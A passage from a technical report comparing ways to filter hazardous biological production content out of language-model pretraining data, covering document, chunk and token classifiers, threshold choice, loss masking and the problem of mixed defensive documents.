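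An experiment by Rathi and Radford suggests that a token classifier can partly overcome coarse training labels. They asked a large language model to label whole documents or sentences as medical or not, then gave every token the label of its document or sentence. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens than one trained on token-by-token labels. They were also only marginally worse as filters, although the gap grew with the size of the model trained on the filtered data. The conditions were favourable because the non-medical documents came from many fields, including biology, chemistry and philosophy, so ordinary scientific language often appeared under both labels.

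Rathi and Radford trained a small, weak classifier, used it to label more text, and trained a larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier outperformed the weak one when the labels covered individual tokens, but consistently did worse when they covered whole documents. One likely reason is that a document supplies thousands of token labels but only one document label, so document-level training has far fewer examples over which errors can cancel out.

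### Rewrites and labels from a larger model

Because the forget set contains only scientific papers, O'Brien and colleagues also trained the classifier on rewrites like those used to test the keyword list. They turned every target paper and a sample of the general ones into a lecture, an exam and an article. The lecture instructions asked for a conversational tone, rhetorical questions and slide cues. The article had to explain complex ideas clearly, and the exam had to test technical knowledge found mainly in the source paper. The team kept all versions of a paper in the same part of the data, so they never tested the classifier on a rewrite of a paper it had been trained on.

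Each rewrite gets the same label as its source paper. A lecture or an article probably keeps roughly the paper's mix of content, but an exam can be more selective. If a paper covers both laboratory work and a vaccine trial, the model might write ten questions about the trial and none about the laboratory work, and the exam would still count as target content. Rewrites make up about two-thirds of the target examples, so an error in one paper's label usually appears four times.

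| Training examples | Target | Not target |
|---|---|---|
| Original papers and other expert-sorted texts | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewrites | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The "not target" column also includes texts on other subjects, such as WMDP's collection on offensive cybersecurity. Text about attacking computers counts as harmless here because the filter targets biology. A developer who wanted to remove exploit code would have to reverse those labels, and would then have the same problem with threat reports that are only partly hazardous.

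For the web pages, O'Brien and colleagues told Llama to label a page as target content if it matched any item on a list of categories, and to lean towards that label for technical text about COVID. Under the one-match rule, a mixed document is target content no matter how little production content it holds. The rule suits a filter meant to miss as little as possible, but the classifier gets no information about how much of a page is hazardous, because a page with one hazardous sentence receives the same label as a page that is entirely hazardous.

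### Separating the subject from the purpose

A classifier with only two labels has no category for text that discusses a danger in order to prevent it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) uses three: "safe" for unrelated text, "topical" for neutral or educational discussion of a harm, and "toxic" for text that promotes or enables it. The paper covers hate, misinformation, sexual content, self-harm and crime rather than weapons, but some of its examples are close to this report's subject. It labels cybersecurity advice and lessons in ethical hacking "topical" and a detailed guide to financial fraud "toxic".

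The extra label matters because topical pages are common. Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to label three million web pages, one million from each of three corpora. In FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, 10.6% of pages were topical and 3.9% were toxic. In C4, the shares were 6.8% and 2.1%. A filter that removed everything on these subjects would delete about three topical pages for every toxic one.

However, the distinction is hard to apply. Two experienced reviewers labelled 491 pages, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Mendu and colleagues trained a classifier on GPT-4o's labels, most of its false positives were pages that reported an incident of hate or violence without endorsing it. GPT-4o also had trouble with these pages.

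Labeling a mixed document by its purpose creates the opposite problem. Most clinical reviews have a defensive purpose, so the toxin review described earlier would probably count as topical, and a filter that removed only toxic pages would keep the review's production passage. Three labels protect more defensive text than two, but each still applies to the whole page.

### Anthropic's comparison of methods

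Chen and colleagues at Anthropic compared six ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One was the keyword-density list described earlier, which they left out of the accuracy test. The other five were:

- a small language model with extra training on labelled harmful and harmless text, which they call the finetuned classifier
- a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written rules about what to flag, which they call the prompted classifier
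- a comparison of how well two models predict a document, where one of them has had extra training on harmful text and should therefore predict similar text better
- the same comparison, but with harmful documents placed in the model's prompt instead of the extra training
- fastText, a very cheap method that looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words

The test documents were synthetic because no labelled ones were available. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A version of the same model that does not refuse requests wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Each document therefore answered a single question and counted as either wholly harmful or wholly harmless.

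Chen and colleagues report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), that is high only when both are high. The prompted classifier scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the finetuned classifier at 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on an entire pretraining corpus, so the team used the finetuned classifier for that and tried adding the prompted one as a second step.

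Adding the prompted classifier as a second step made the filter worse. Chen and colleagues trained models on the filtered data and measured their hazardous knowledge with WMDP questions. The finetuned classifier alone reduced that knowledge, but the two classifiers together raised it slightly. To explain this, the team suggest that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, whereas a finetuned model can learn finer distinctions from labelled examples.

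The lack of mixed documents in the test may have contributed, though this is an inference that Chen and colleagues do not make. A prompted classifier might recognise the toxin review as a clinical text and pass it, including the production passage. A test made of single answers would never expose that mistake. This can explain only part of the result, because a filter that passes too many documents should produce a model much like the unfiltered one, not a more knowledgeable one. The slight rise may be chance variation between training runs.

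Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged text and found that the samples matched what the team wanted to remove. This is useful evidence that the filter flagged text on the right subject, but it doesn't show how much other material the flagged documents contained.

### From test sets to real corpora

Like the keyword list, a classifier loses precision on a real corpus, even if it scored well on a test set. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of target documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision is 99% and its F1 is 0.97. In a corpus where one document in 1,000 is a target, the same error rates mean it flags about ten harmless documents for every target, so its precision falls to about 9%.

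Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, checked an existing safety classifier on a real corpus. The classifier scores documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescored a sample. Of 975 documents the classifier had scored 5, Claude confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% to be benign. It also gave lower scores to 85% of the documents scored 3 and 98% of those scored 4.

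Typical false positives included source code, records of who owns a web address, and safety data sheets. A safety data sheet explains how to store and handle a chemical, what protective equipment to wear, and what to do after a spill or an exposure. Its content is almost entirely defensive, but it names a dangerous substance and describes the injuries it causes. Minder and colleagues don't report how many of the errors were safety data sheets. They audited only flagged documents, so they didn't measure how much harmful text the classifier missed. The classifier also covers many kinds of harm, and one built for weapons content might do better.

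O'Brien and colleagues did not measure their classifier's accuracy on the corpora they filtered, because labelling enough documents would have been too difficult. They read examples and concluded that the false positive rate was probably high. One removed document was a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID. The instruction to lean towards target content on technical COVID text may have made the classifier too likely to flag the subject, although nobody has tested this. Another was a set of English-to-French translation exercises, one of which mentioned drought monitoring. The team suspect that the French text caused this error, because the classifier was trained only on English.

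### How one chunk removes a whole document

O'Brien and colleagues used a version of the ModernBERT model as their classifier. It reads text in chunks of up to 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 English words. One chunk above the threshold removes the whole document, so long documents are more likely to be removed by mistake.

Let *f* be the chance that the classifier wrongly flags a harmless chunk. If the errors are independent, all *n* chunks of a harmless document pass with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of losing the document is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. The table shows this chance for two invented values of *f*.

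| Chunks | Approximate length in words | Chance of removal if *f* = 1% | Chance of removal if *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 12,000 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 60,000 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 17 | 100,000 | 16% | 1.7% |
| 60 | 370,000 | 45% | 6% |

If a filter removes a whole document whenever any chunk is flagged, a 1% false alarm rate per chunk would wrongly remove nearly half of all harmless 60-chunk reference books. Reducing that to one book in a hundred would require a false alarm rate of about one chunk in 6,000. The rule matters much less for most journal articles, which fit into one or two chunks.

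Like listed terms, false alarms tend to cluster within a document, which weakens the effect of length. If the chunks in a book always passed or failed together, the chance of losing the book would stay at 1% regardless of length. For ten chunks with a 1% false alarm rate each, the true figure should lie between 1% and 9.6%. The 1% rate is an average across subjects, and a chapter on viruses is much more likely to cause a false alarm than one on broken bones.

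The same arithmetic makes the rule good at catching hazardous content. If the classifier detects 80% of hazardous chunks and a book contains three, the probability that it misses all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, again assuming independent errors, so the filter removes the book more than 99% of the time. This is a strong argument for the rule for developers who mainly worry about missing hazardous content.

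A chunk of 8,192 tokens can also mix hazardous and harmless text. The 10,000-word toxin review would span two chunks. If the production passage fell in the first, the classifier would have to judge about 6,000 words, only 700 of them about production. Smaller chunks would isolate the passage better, but each document would then have more chunks that could be wrongly flagged.

Smaller chunks also give the classifier less context. O'Brien and colleagues tried two older models before choosing ModernBERT, and they think its longer context window explains its better results. When Mendu and colleagues doubled their classifier's window from 512 to 1,024 tokens, its F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.85, with small gains in both precision and recall.

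### Highest score, average score or share of chunks

A filter could judge a document by its highest chunk score, its average chunk score, or the share of its chunks that score above some level. The table applies all three methods to invented scores for the toxin review, split into five chunks of 2,000 words, and for three other documents for comparison.

| Document | Chunk scores | Highest | Average | Share above 0.5 |
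|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin review with one production passage | 0.05, 0.92, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 20% |
| Treatment guideline with one false alarm | 0.05, 0.62, 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 20% |
| Textbook with the same production passage | one of 0.92, forty-nine of 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 2% |
| Vaccine review with no production content | five of 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |

If the filter removes any document whose highest score is above 0.5, it catches both documents with production content but also deletes the harmless guideline. If it removes documents only when their average score is above 0.5, or when more than a quarter of their chunks score above 0.5, it keeps all four. Either of these rules keeps the harmless guideline but leaves the production passage in the corpus twice.

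Lowering the average needed for removal to 0.2 removes the toxin review and keeps the guideline, but it also removes the vaccine review, which contains no production content but looks mildly suspicious throughout. The textbook still passes because averaging, like the keyword-density score, lets its 49 ordinary chunks dilute the hazardous one.

Even a method that never splits the document can average over its contents. FastText averages the vectors it has learned for the words and word pairs in a text, and methods that compare two models' predictions usually average over all the tokens. Both would therefore tend to overlook 700 words of production content in a long review. Chen and colleagues could not have seen this because their test included no mixed documents.

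Taking the highest score from any part of a document does not help a classifier detect harms it was not built to detect. Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used tool for detecting abusive comments, by cutting web pages into chunks of 500 characters and keeping the highest score. Its precision was 80%, but it found only 51% of the toxic pages, mainly because it was built to detect a narrower range of harms.

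### The threshold as a cost ratio

Choosing a threshold implies a judgment about which error is worse. Suppose the classifier's score is the true probability *p* that a document contains target content. Let *M* be the loss from keeping a target document and *L* the loss from deleting a harmless one. The expected loss is *pM* from keeping the document and (1 − *p*)*L* from deleting it, so deleting it is better when *p* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *M*). A developer who deletes everything above a threshold *t* is therefore acting as if *M*/*L* = (1 − *t*)/*t*.

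A threshold of 0.5 gives equal weight to missing a target document and deleting a harmless one. O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105. If the scores were true probabilities, this would weight a missed target document about 94 times as heavily as a deleted harmless one (0.9895/0.0105), and the filter would delete a document even if it had a 98% chance of being harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold so that the filter would remove about 5% of the data for the final training stage, and they deliberately did little further tuning. The cost ratio is a by-product of that decision. If the corpus had contained more virology, removing 5% with the same classifier would have required a higher threshold and implied a different ratio, even if the team's view of the risks had not changed. They also released a model whose training data was filtered at a threshold of 0.5, which removed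 less than half as much of the final-stage data.

There is also good reason to doubt that the scores are true probabilities. About 34% of the classifier's training examples were target content, compared with about 11% of the flagged web pages that Llama labelled, so the classifier will tend to overestimate the probability that one of those pages is target content. If this were the only difference between the two sets, a score of 0.0105 would correspond to a real probability of about 0.26%, and the implied cost ratio would be about 380 instead of 94. The actual figure is unknown because the web pages also differ from the training examples in other ways.

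Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.939 by looking at trained models, as a point where hazardous knowledge fell without a significant loss elsewhere. This threshold can't be compared directly with the other team's 0.01, because the classifiers had different training data and neither team shows that its scores match real probabilities. A score of 0.939 from one might identify the same documents as a score of 0.01 from the other. If the scores were real probabilities, a threshold of 0.939 would imply that losing a harmless document is about 15 times worse than keeping a harmful one, which is the opposite of the preference implied by 0.01.

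For most of their experiments, Rathi and Radford used the threshold that gave the highest F1. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not match a developer's priorities. In the invented table of 1,000 documents near the start, the low threshold has an F1 of 0.72 and the high one 0.74. Choosing by F1 would favour the high threshold, even though it misses 37 of the 100 target documents and the low one misses only 10.

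In a separate experiment, Rathi and Radford accepted lower precision in return for higher recall. They found that larger models could still learn most of the wanted material from the remaining text, because an aggressive filter removes nearly all of the unwanted subject but only part of other subjects. However, more aggressive filtering made the models worse at predicting text outside medicine.

The right threshold also depends on what happens to flagged text. Minder and colleagues chose a low threshold mainly because they wanted to add short comments about values to harmful documents, not delete them. A false positive then meant only an unnecessary comment on a harmless page. They also trained a comparison model that learned nothing from documents above the same threshold, so every false positive meant lost training text. Glarou and Jaggi applied two cut-offs to one set of scores. They removed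 the highest-scoring 20% of the corpus from ordinary training, but used only the top 5% to train the model actively against the unwanted subject. They did not test how classifier errors affect the result.

The simple cost formula assumes that correctly deleting a target document does no harm, but deleting a mixed document also removes its other material, which in the toxin review is 9,300 words. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping one word of production content is 94 times as bad as losing one word of anything else. Keeping the review then does 700 × 94 = 65,800 units of harm, while deleting it does 9,300, so deletion is better. If the same passage appears in a 100,000-word textbook, keeping the book still does 65,800 units of harm but deleting it does 99,300, so the book should be kept.

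A filter that removes a document for one high-scoring chunk cannot make this distinction. It applies the same threshold to the review and the textbook, and it is more likely to delete the textbook because the textbook has more chunks that could trigger a false alarm.

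## Can the production passage be cut and the rest kept?

A filter can cut a production passage and keep the rest of the document if it can tell where the passage starts and ends. Filters that work on individual tokens come closest to doing this. In the main experiment so far, they removed a subject from a language model with less damage to a neighbouring subject than filters that delete whole documents. However, that experiment separated two subjects, medicine and biology. A mixed document usually covers one subject for two purposes, which are harder to separate.

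### Paragraph and sentence filters

The simplest way to cut part of a document is to score each paragraph or sentence and delete the ones above a threshold. According to Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, the builders of Dolma removed whole documents or spans that they judged risky. Wang and colleagues took Reddit documents that had failed Dolma's toxicity filter and scored their sentences with Dolma's classifier. Of the about 212 million tokens in these documents, 34 million were in sentences the classifier scored as almost certainly toxic, 97 million were in sentences it scored as almost certainly harmless, and 81 million were in sentences with scores in between. Deleting the whole documents would remove almost three clearly harmless tokens for every clearly toxic one.

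Deleting sentences can also harm a model's performance. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports on small models trained on a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting all of those sentences slightly harmed performance, and deleting the same number of harmless sentences harmed it about as much. The harm therefore probably came from having less text, or text with gaps in it, rather than from losing the toxic sentences in particular.

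A filter that classifies one sentence at a time also lacks context. "Rinse it again until the water runs clear" could come from first-aid advice or a laboratory procedure, and only the neighbouring sentences show which. If a sentence contains both kinds of content, the filter must still keep or delete all of it.

### How a token filter learns what to remove

Token filters classify each word separately, using the surrounding text. In the most detailed test, Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge from a model while keeping its knowledge of biology. Their definition of medicine, based mostly on the topics in three sets of medical exam questions, covers symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, medical devices, human physiology, virology and immunology. It excludes public health, epidemiology, psychiatry, pregnancy and non-medical biochemistry.

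To train a token classifier, they needed text with a label on every token, which is much rarer than text with a label on every document. They made the labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool for interpreting what happens inside a language model. A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, and each number contributes to many meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of "features" drawn from a much larger set. Only a few features are active for any one token, so each tends to correspond to a recognisable idea. One feature might respond to health information in general, and another to research on a single drug.

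Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B. They produced the labels in three steps:

1. One language model wrote a short description of each feature, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. After dropping features whose descriptions fitted poorly, Rathi and Radford had 600 medical features.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of those features were far more active than usual (four standard deviations above their average). Requiring two features kept out many biochemistry terms that would activate only a general health feature.
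3. They then spread the labels to neighbouring tokens. A token next to a medical one also became medical if any medical feature was active on it at all, and they repeated this until no more labels changed.

The third step allows the filter to catch a whole phrase instead of a single technical word.

Running Gemma and the autoencoder over an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled 128,000 documents, about three-quarters of them academic papers. They used 8.2 million tokens from these documents to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run. The classifier uses two language models with 224 million parameters (adjustable numbers) each. One reads left to right and the other right to left, so the score for a word reflects the text on both sides. Its F1 on web pages was 0.894, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model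 with 395 million parameters.

Such a filter can require little compute compared with training. Running a model on a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. By this rough estimate, scoring the corpus with the paired classifier would add about 8% to the compute needed to train a model with 1.8 billion parameters, but only about 0.15% for one with 100 billion.

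### Masking the loss or replacing the token

The loss measures how badly a language model predicted a token. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of using the classifier's labels:

- **Loss masking** ignores the loss on medical tokens. The model gets no training in predicting them, but it still reads them as context for later words.
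- **Removal** replaces each medical token with a placeholder and ignores the loss there too, so the model never reads the original word.

If the filter flags only "antidote" in the sentence "The nurse gave the antidote and called the ward", loss masking keeps the model from learning to predict "antidote" but lets it use the word when predicting "called the ward". Removal leaves a blank in place of "antidote", so the model has to predict "called the ward" without seeing the word.

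Loss masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something from the masked words. Wang and colleagues relied on this effect when they continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on toxic Reddit documents, masking the loss on the toxic sentences. Its internal representations became better at distinguishing toxic from harmless comments, yet it produced much less toxic text than a model trained on the same documents without masking. A third model, trained only on the harmless sentences from those documents, did not get better at recognising toxicity. In a second experiment, models trained on documents about invented entities could answer questions about those entities while avoiding their names.

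A model may still learn something from words masked from the loss. This could be useful if a developer wants the model to recognise a dangerous request, but it is a drawback if the aim is to keep the knowledge out. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers to see how quickly each caught up with an unfiltered model. Going by their reported ratios, the model trained with loss masking needed about twice as much medical text as one trained on filtered documents, and the model trained with removal needed nearly nine times as much. The gap between masking and removal fits the idea that models learn from masked words.

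### Token filters against document filters

Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. For the most direct comparison, they varied the thresholds of a token filter and a document filter so that each removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They then trained models with 521 million parameters on the filtered data and measured the loss on medical and biology papers. When both filters raised the loss on medical papers by the same amount, the token filter raised the loss on biology papers less.

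Much of this is because the documents mix medical and other text. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical according to the autoencoder labels. Deleting those documents would remove as much other text as medical text. The document filter also kept every medical phrase in the documents it passed.

The advantage grew with model size. To measure it, Rathi and Radford estimated how much training compute an unfiltered model would need to do as badly on medical text as a filtered one. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, document filtering was equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of about 30, and token removal was equivalent to a cut of more than 7,000 times.

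The figure of 7,000 probably depends on extending a trend beyond the models that were trained. A model with twice as many parameters is also trained on twice as much text, so compute grows with the square of model size, and the largest model used roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any in the main series. The gap between the two filters is still very large, but the exact factor is uncertain.

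Loss on medical text could also overstate how well a token filter works, since the filter acts on that loss directly. Rathi and Radford therefore tested their largest models on multiple-choice questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on one of those exams and on a third set of medical questions. They also did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology, but no worse on other sciences or on non-science subjects.

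Filtering was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40% of the way through training. A developer who cuts production passages only from the final stage of training may therefore get much less protection than these results suggest.

### How accurate do the labels have to be?

Even the best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder labels on about 11% of tokens. To test the effect of more errors, Rathi and Radford flipped some of its decisions at random, from medical to non-medical or the reverse. Flipping a share *r* of the decisions raised the error rate by less than *r*, to 0.11 + 0.78*r*, because some flips corrected existing mistakes. Flipping one decision in ten gives an error rate of about 19%. The first extra errors weakened the filter considerably, and later ones did progressively less harm.

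Random flips scatter mistakes evenly through the text, while a real classifier is more likely to miss a whole sentence because its style is unfamiliar, or to hide a harmless paragraph because its vocabulary looks suspicious. Missing seventy words scattered through a 700-word production passage may teach a model something different from missing seventy consecutive words that describe a complete step. The experiment shows that accuracy matters, but it can't show how much damage one missed sentence would do.

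More encouragingly, token classifiers trained on sentence or document labels were only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. Rathi and Radford suggest that these coarser labels could help in harder domains, where a small model's autoencoder might not have features fine enough to label tokens. A developer looking for production content could have a large language model label sentences, then train a token classifier on those labels.

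### A second test with different settings

Glarou and Jaggi also trained models with document and token filters, as baselines for a different method. They used the same kind of web pages, the same target and the version of token filtering that removes tokens. The table shows how much each filter raised a model's loss on questions, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. The last column, calculated for this report, divides the biology figure by the medical one.

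| Parameters | Filter | Biology questions | Medical questions | Biology loss per unit of medical loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | Document | +0.49 | +1.39 | 0.35 |
| 113 million | Token | +0.80 | +2.39 | 0.33 |
| 224 million | Document | +0.30 | +1.24 | 0.24 |
| 224 million | Token | +0.61 | +2.47 | 0.25 |
| 521 million | Document | +0.40 | +1.37 | 0.29 |
| 521 million | Token | +0.72 | +2.61 | 0.28 |
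| 1,030 million | Document | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.35 |
| 1,030 million | Token | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.33 |

In the largest models, token filtering raised the loss on biology questions by 1.01, compared with 0.44 for document filtering. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of each token in a correct biology answer fell by a factor of about 2.7 with token filtering and 1.6 with document filtering. For medical answers, it fell by a factor of about 21 with token filtering and 3.6 with document filtering.

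The token filter did more harm to biology, but it also removed far more medical knowledge. The two filters were not equally strict, so these results don't necessarily contradict Rathi and Radford. Both did about the same harm to biology per unit of medical loss (last column). That ratio can't settle which filter is better, because the harm may rise faster as a filter gets stricter. A fair test would need a document filter strict enough to raise medical loss by 3.04, or a token filter mild enough to raise it by only 1.27.

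Glarou and Jaggi set the document filter to miss as little as possible. It removed 20% of all tokens and caught 99% of medical documents, but fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. They set the token filter to hide 15% of tokens because, at the smallest model size, this matched the general loss of their own method. They raised it to 20% for the largest models. The threshold with the best F1 would have hidden 9.2%. If the true share of medical tokens was close to that, more than half of the tokens hidden at 20% were not medical. Many of them were probably biology terms, since those look most like medical ones.

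The document filter had already removed nearly every document that counted as medical, so most of the remaining medical text must have been in documents about something else. A stricter document filter would have had to delete those documents too, including their nonmedical text. A token filter can cut the medical phrases and leave the rest, which may explain how it removed so much more medical knowledge.

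The length of training may also have favoured the document filter. All models of a given size trained for the same number of steps. Other pages could take the place of those the document filter deleted, but each word the token filter hid left a placeholder that still took up space. At the largest model size, placeholders therefore probably made up about a fifth of the token-filtered model's training data. This fits the results on ordinary web text, where document filtering lowered the loss by 0.02 and token filtering raised it by 0.06.

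Token filtering was harder to reverse than document filtering in both studies. Among Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, the token-filtered one had to be fine-tuned on 230,000 tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers, compared with 100,000 for the document-filtered one. Both are small amounts of text, but matching that loss did not restore most of the missing medical knowledge. A token-filtered model with 521 million parameters started with a loss on medical questions 2.64 above the unfiltered model's, and was still 2.34 above it after matching its loss on the papers. With the method Glarou and Jaggi proposed, which regularly trains the model to get worse at predicting the most medical documents, the largest model needed about 20 times as much text to match the unfiltered model's loss on the papers as it did with document filtering alone.

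### Masking a few words or discarding the record

In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared masking tokens with discarding whole records, though for private information instead of hazardous knowledge. They invented 100 private values, such as account numbers and recovery codes, and put each into 100 conversations about coding, so that 10,000 of the 11,250 conversations contained one. To find the values, they selected stretches of text to which a public language model gave a low probability.

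They then fine-tuned a model with about 20 billion parameters on the conversations, treating the selected text in several ways. To test privacy, they gave the model roughly the first three-quarters of each value and checked whether it could approximately complete the rest in 128 attempts. To test usefulness, they gave it five attempts at each of a set of programming tasks that required a software library it had not been able to use before.

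| Treatment of the selected text | Private values recovered | Programming tasks solved | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 60.6% | 3 |
| Mask the loss | 2.3% | 66.9% | 3 |
| Hide the text from later tokens | 4.0% | 50.0% | 1 |
| Mask the loss and hide the text | 4.0% | 67.7% | 1 |
| Discard every record that contains any | 2.0% | 28.0% | 1 |

Masking and discarding protected the private values about equally well, but the model trained with masking solved more than twice as many tasks. Discarding did badly because it left only 293 of the 11,250 records. Since 1,250 records had contained no private value, at least 957 of the discarded records were clean. Discarding resembles the rule that deletes a document for one high-scoring chunk, except that a single token was enough to remove a record.

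The size of the gap may not carry over to pretraining. Tyagi and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed, so the model went through the 293 surviving records about 77 times, compared with twice in the other conditions. A pretraining corpus is large enough that other documents can replace most of those a filter deletes. The discarding result also comes from a single run.

In the fourth row, hiding the selected text from later tokens, as well as masking its loss, did not reduce the number of tasks solved. This is some evidence that gaps do little harm, but an account number seldom helps a reader understand the code around it. Hiding a sentence about a toxin's chemistry could do more harm if the next sentence explains a blood test that depends on it.

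Their detection method would also be poor at finding production content. It worked well for private values in code, but was no better than chance at telling fabricated citations from real ones, because both looked ordinary. A production passage in standard scientific prose may look ordinary too.

Tyagi and colleagues also point out that the share of tokens a filter masks is not enough to predict what a model can learn. Two filters might each mask 95% of the private text, but if one always misses the same account number, the model will train on that number a hundred times. Similarly, if many reviews repeat a production passage in similar words, a classifier that misses it in one review will probably miss it in the others.

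### A split by topic, not by purpose

Rathi and Radford separated medicine from biology by topic. They counted both treatment and virology as medicine, so their classifier never had to keep a sentence about treating an infection while removing one about producing the organism that causes it. The experiments by Glarou and Jaggi use nearly the same definition of medicine and have the same limitation.

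A split by purpose is probably harder. A treatment sentence and a production sentence about the same toxin may both mention its name, chemistry and effects on the body. Lee and colleagues found a similar overlap when they compared a language model's representations of WMDP-Bio questions with those of ordinary virology questions, after reducing each to two dimensions. The region that held 90% of the WMDP-Bio questions also held 43% of the virology ones. Two dimensions can hide differences that the full representation preserves, so a classifier might still separate the two sets, but it would have fewer differences to use than a classifier for medicine.

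The sentence score that Lee and colleagues built comes closer to splitting text by purpose. They collected sentences with words about laboratory manipulation and others with clinical words, then converted each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They subtracted the clinical group's average from the laboratory group's to get a direction from clinical to laboratory language, and a sentence's score shows how closely it points that way. Because the score depends on keywords, a sentence about growing bacteria from a patient's sample would probably score as laboratory work, although its purpose is diagnosis.

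Rathi and Radford's method of spreading labels works when a whole phrase belongs to the target subject. In a mixed document, however, features for the toxin itself might be active in both production and treatment sentences. If a developer counted those features as signs of production, the label could spread from a production sentence into the treatment advice next to it. The developer would need features, or sentence labels, that respond to what the text helps a reader do, and neither team tested this.

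### Separate sections

Token filtering should help most when production content has its own section. The invented toxin review has 700 words on production and 9,300 on other matters. If a developer's production classifier mislabeled 11% of words of either kind, it would hide about 623 production words, miss 77, and wrongly hide about 1,023 others. That is a large loss, but only about a ninth of the 9,300 words that would be lost if the filter deleted the whole review.

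The developer could probably do better by using the words' positions, because most wrongly hidden words would be scattered, whereas the production words come in one block. A rule that hides a word only when most of its neighbours score high would remove many isolated errors and catch some of the missed words. Tyagi and colleagues use a similar rule, which masks a token only if it falls in several overlapping stretches that the filter has selected.

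A single clean cut also leaves the surrounding text mostly intact. The sections on symptoms and treatment remain continuous, and only the sentences next to the cut lose context. Later passages may still refer to the missing text. If the section on diagnosis mentions "the impurity described above", the model will learn that the impurity matters but not what it is.

### Interleaved passages

Gaps are a bigger problem when production and treatment content alternate. At their middle threshold, Lee and colleagues marked 40.5% of sentences. If a filter deleted those sentences and they were scattered at random, about 65% of the remaining sentences would border at least one gap (1 − 0.595 × 0.595). The true share would be lower, because sentences on the same subject tend to cluster, but still far higher than in a review with one production section.

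Deleting a sentence without marking the gap can make the text false. Suppose a review reads: "The antidote works only within six hours. The toxin is a white powder. It stays active for years." If a filter deletes the middle sentence, "it" appears to refer to the antidote, and the model learns something wrong about a treatment. A placeholder reduces this risk because the model can learn that something is missing, but it doesn't restore the meaning of the last sentence.

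Loss masking avoids the false link because the model still reads the middle sentence. The model trains on the defensive sentences normally, with their full context. But it can also use the production sentences to predict the defensive ones, and so may learn some of the production content. For interleaved text, a developer therefore has to choose between damaging the defensive text and letting some production knowledge through. Rathi and Radford measured both methods on medicine as a whole, but not on defensive sentences next to a gap.

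### One fact with two uses

Cutting fails when the same fact serves both purposes, no matter how small the passage removed. In the earlier example of a security notice, a filter that hides the name of the faulty input field keeps it from administrators as well as attackers. Loss masking doesn't solve this, because it reduces the model's ability to state the fact to anyone.

A more accurate classifier would not help either. A token that is useful for both defence and production has no correct label, so the developer has to decide which use matters more.

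A fact that helps doctors or administrators usually appears in many documents, including treatment guidelines and repair instructions that contain no other production content. If the filter hides the fact only in mixed documents, the model can still learn it from these purely defensive ones. To keep the fact out of the model, the filter would have to hide it in both.

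## Can the document be rewritten, or its effect on the model confined?

Instead of deleting or cutting a mixed document, a developer could rewrite it to keep only the defensive content. It could also train on the whole document but confine what the model learns from it to a part of the network that can be removed later. Researchers have tried versions of both on small models, and confinement has had the more encouraging results. But none of the experiments described here tried to separate treatment from production within the same document.

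### Two redaction disputes in biology

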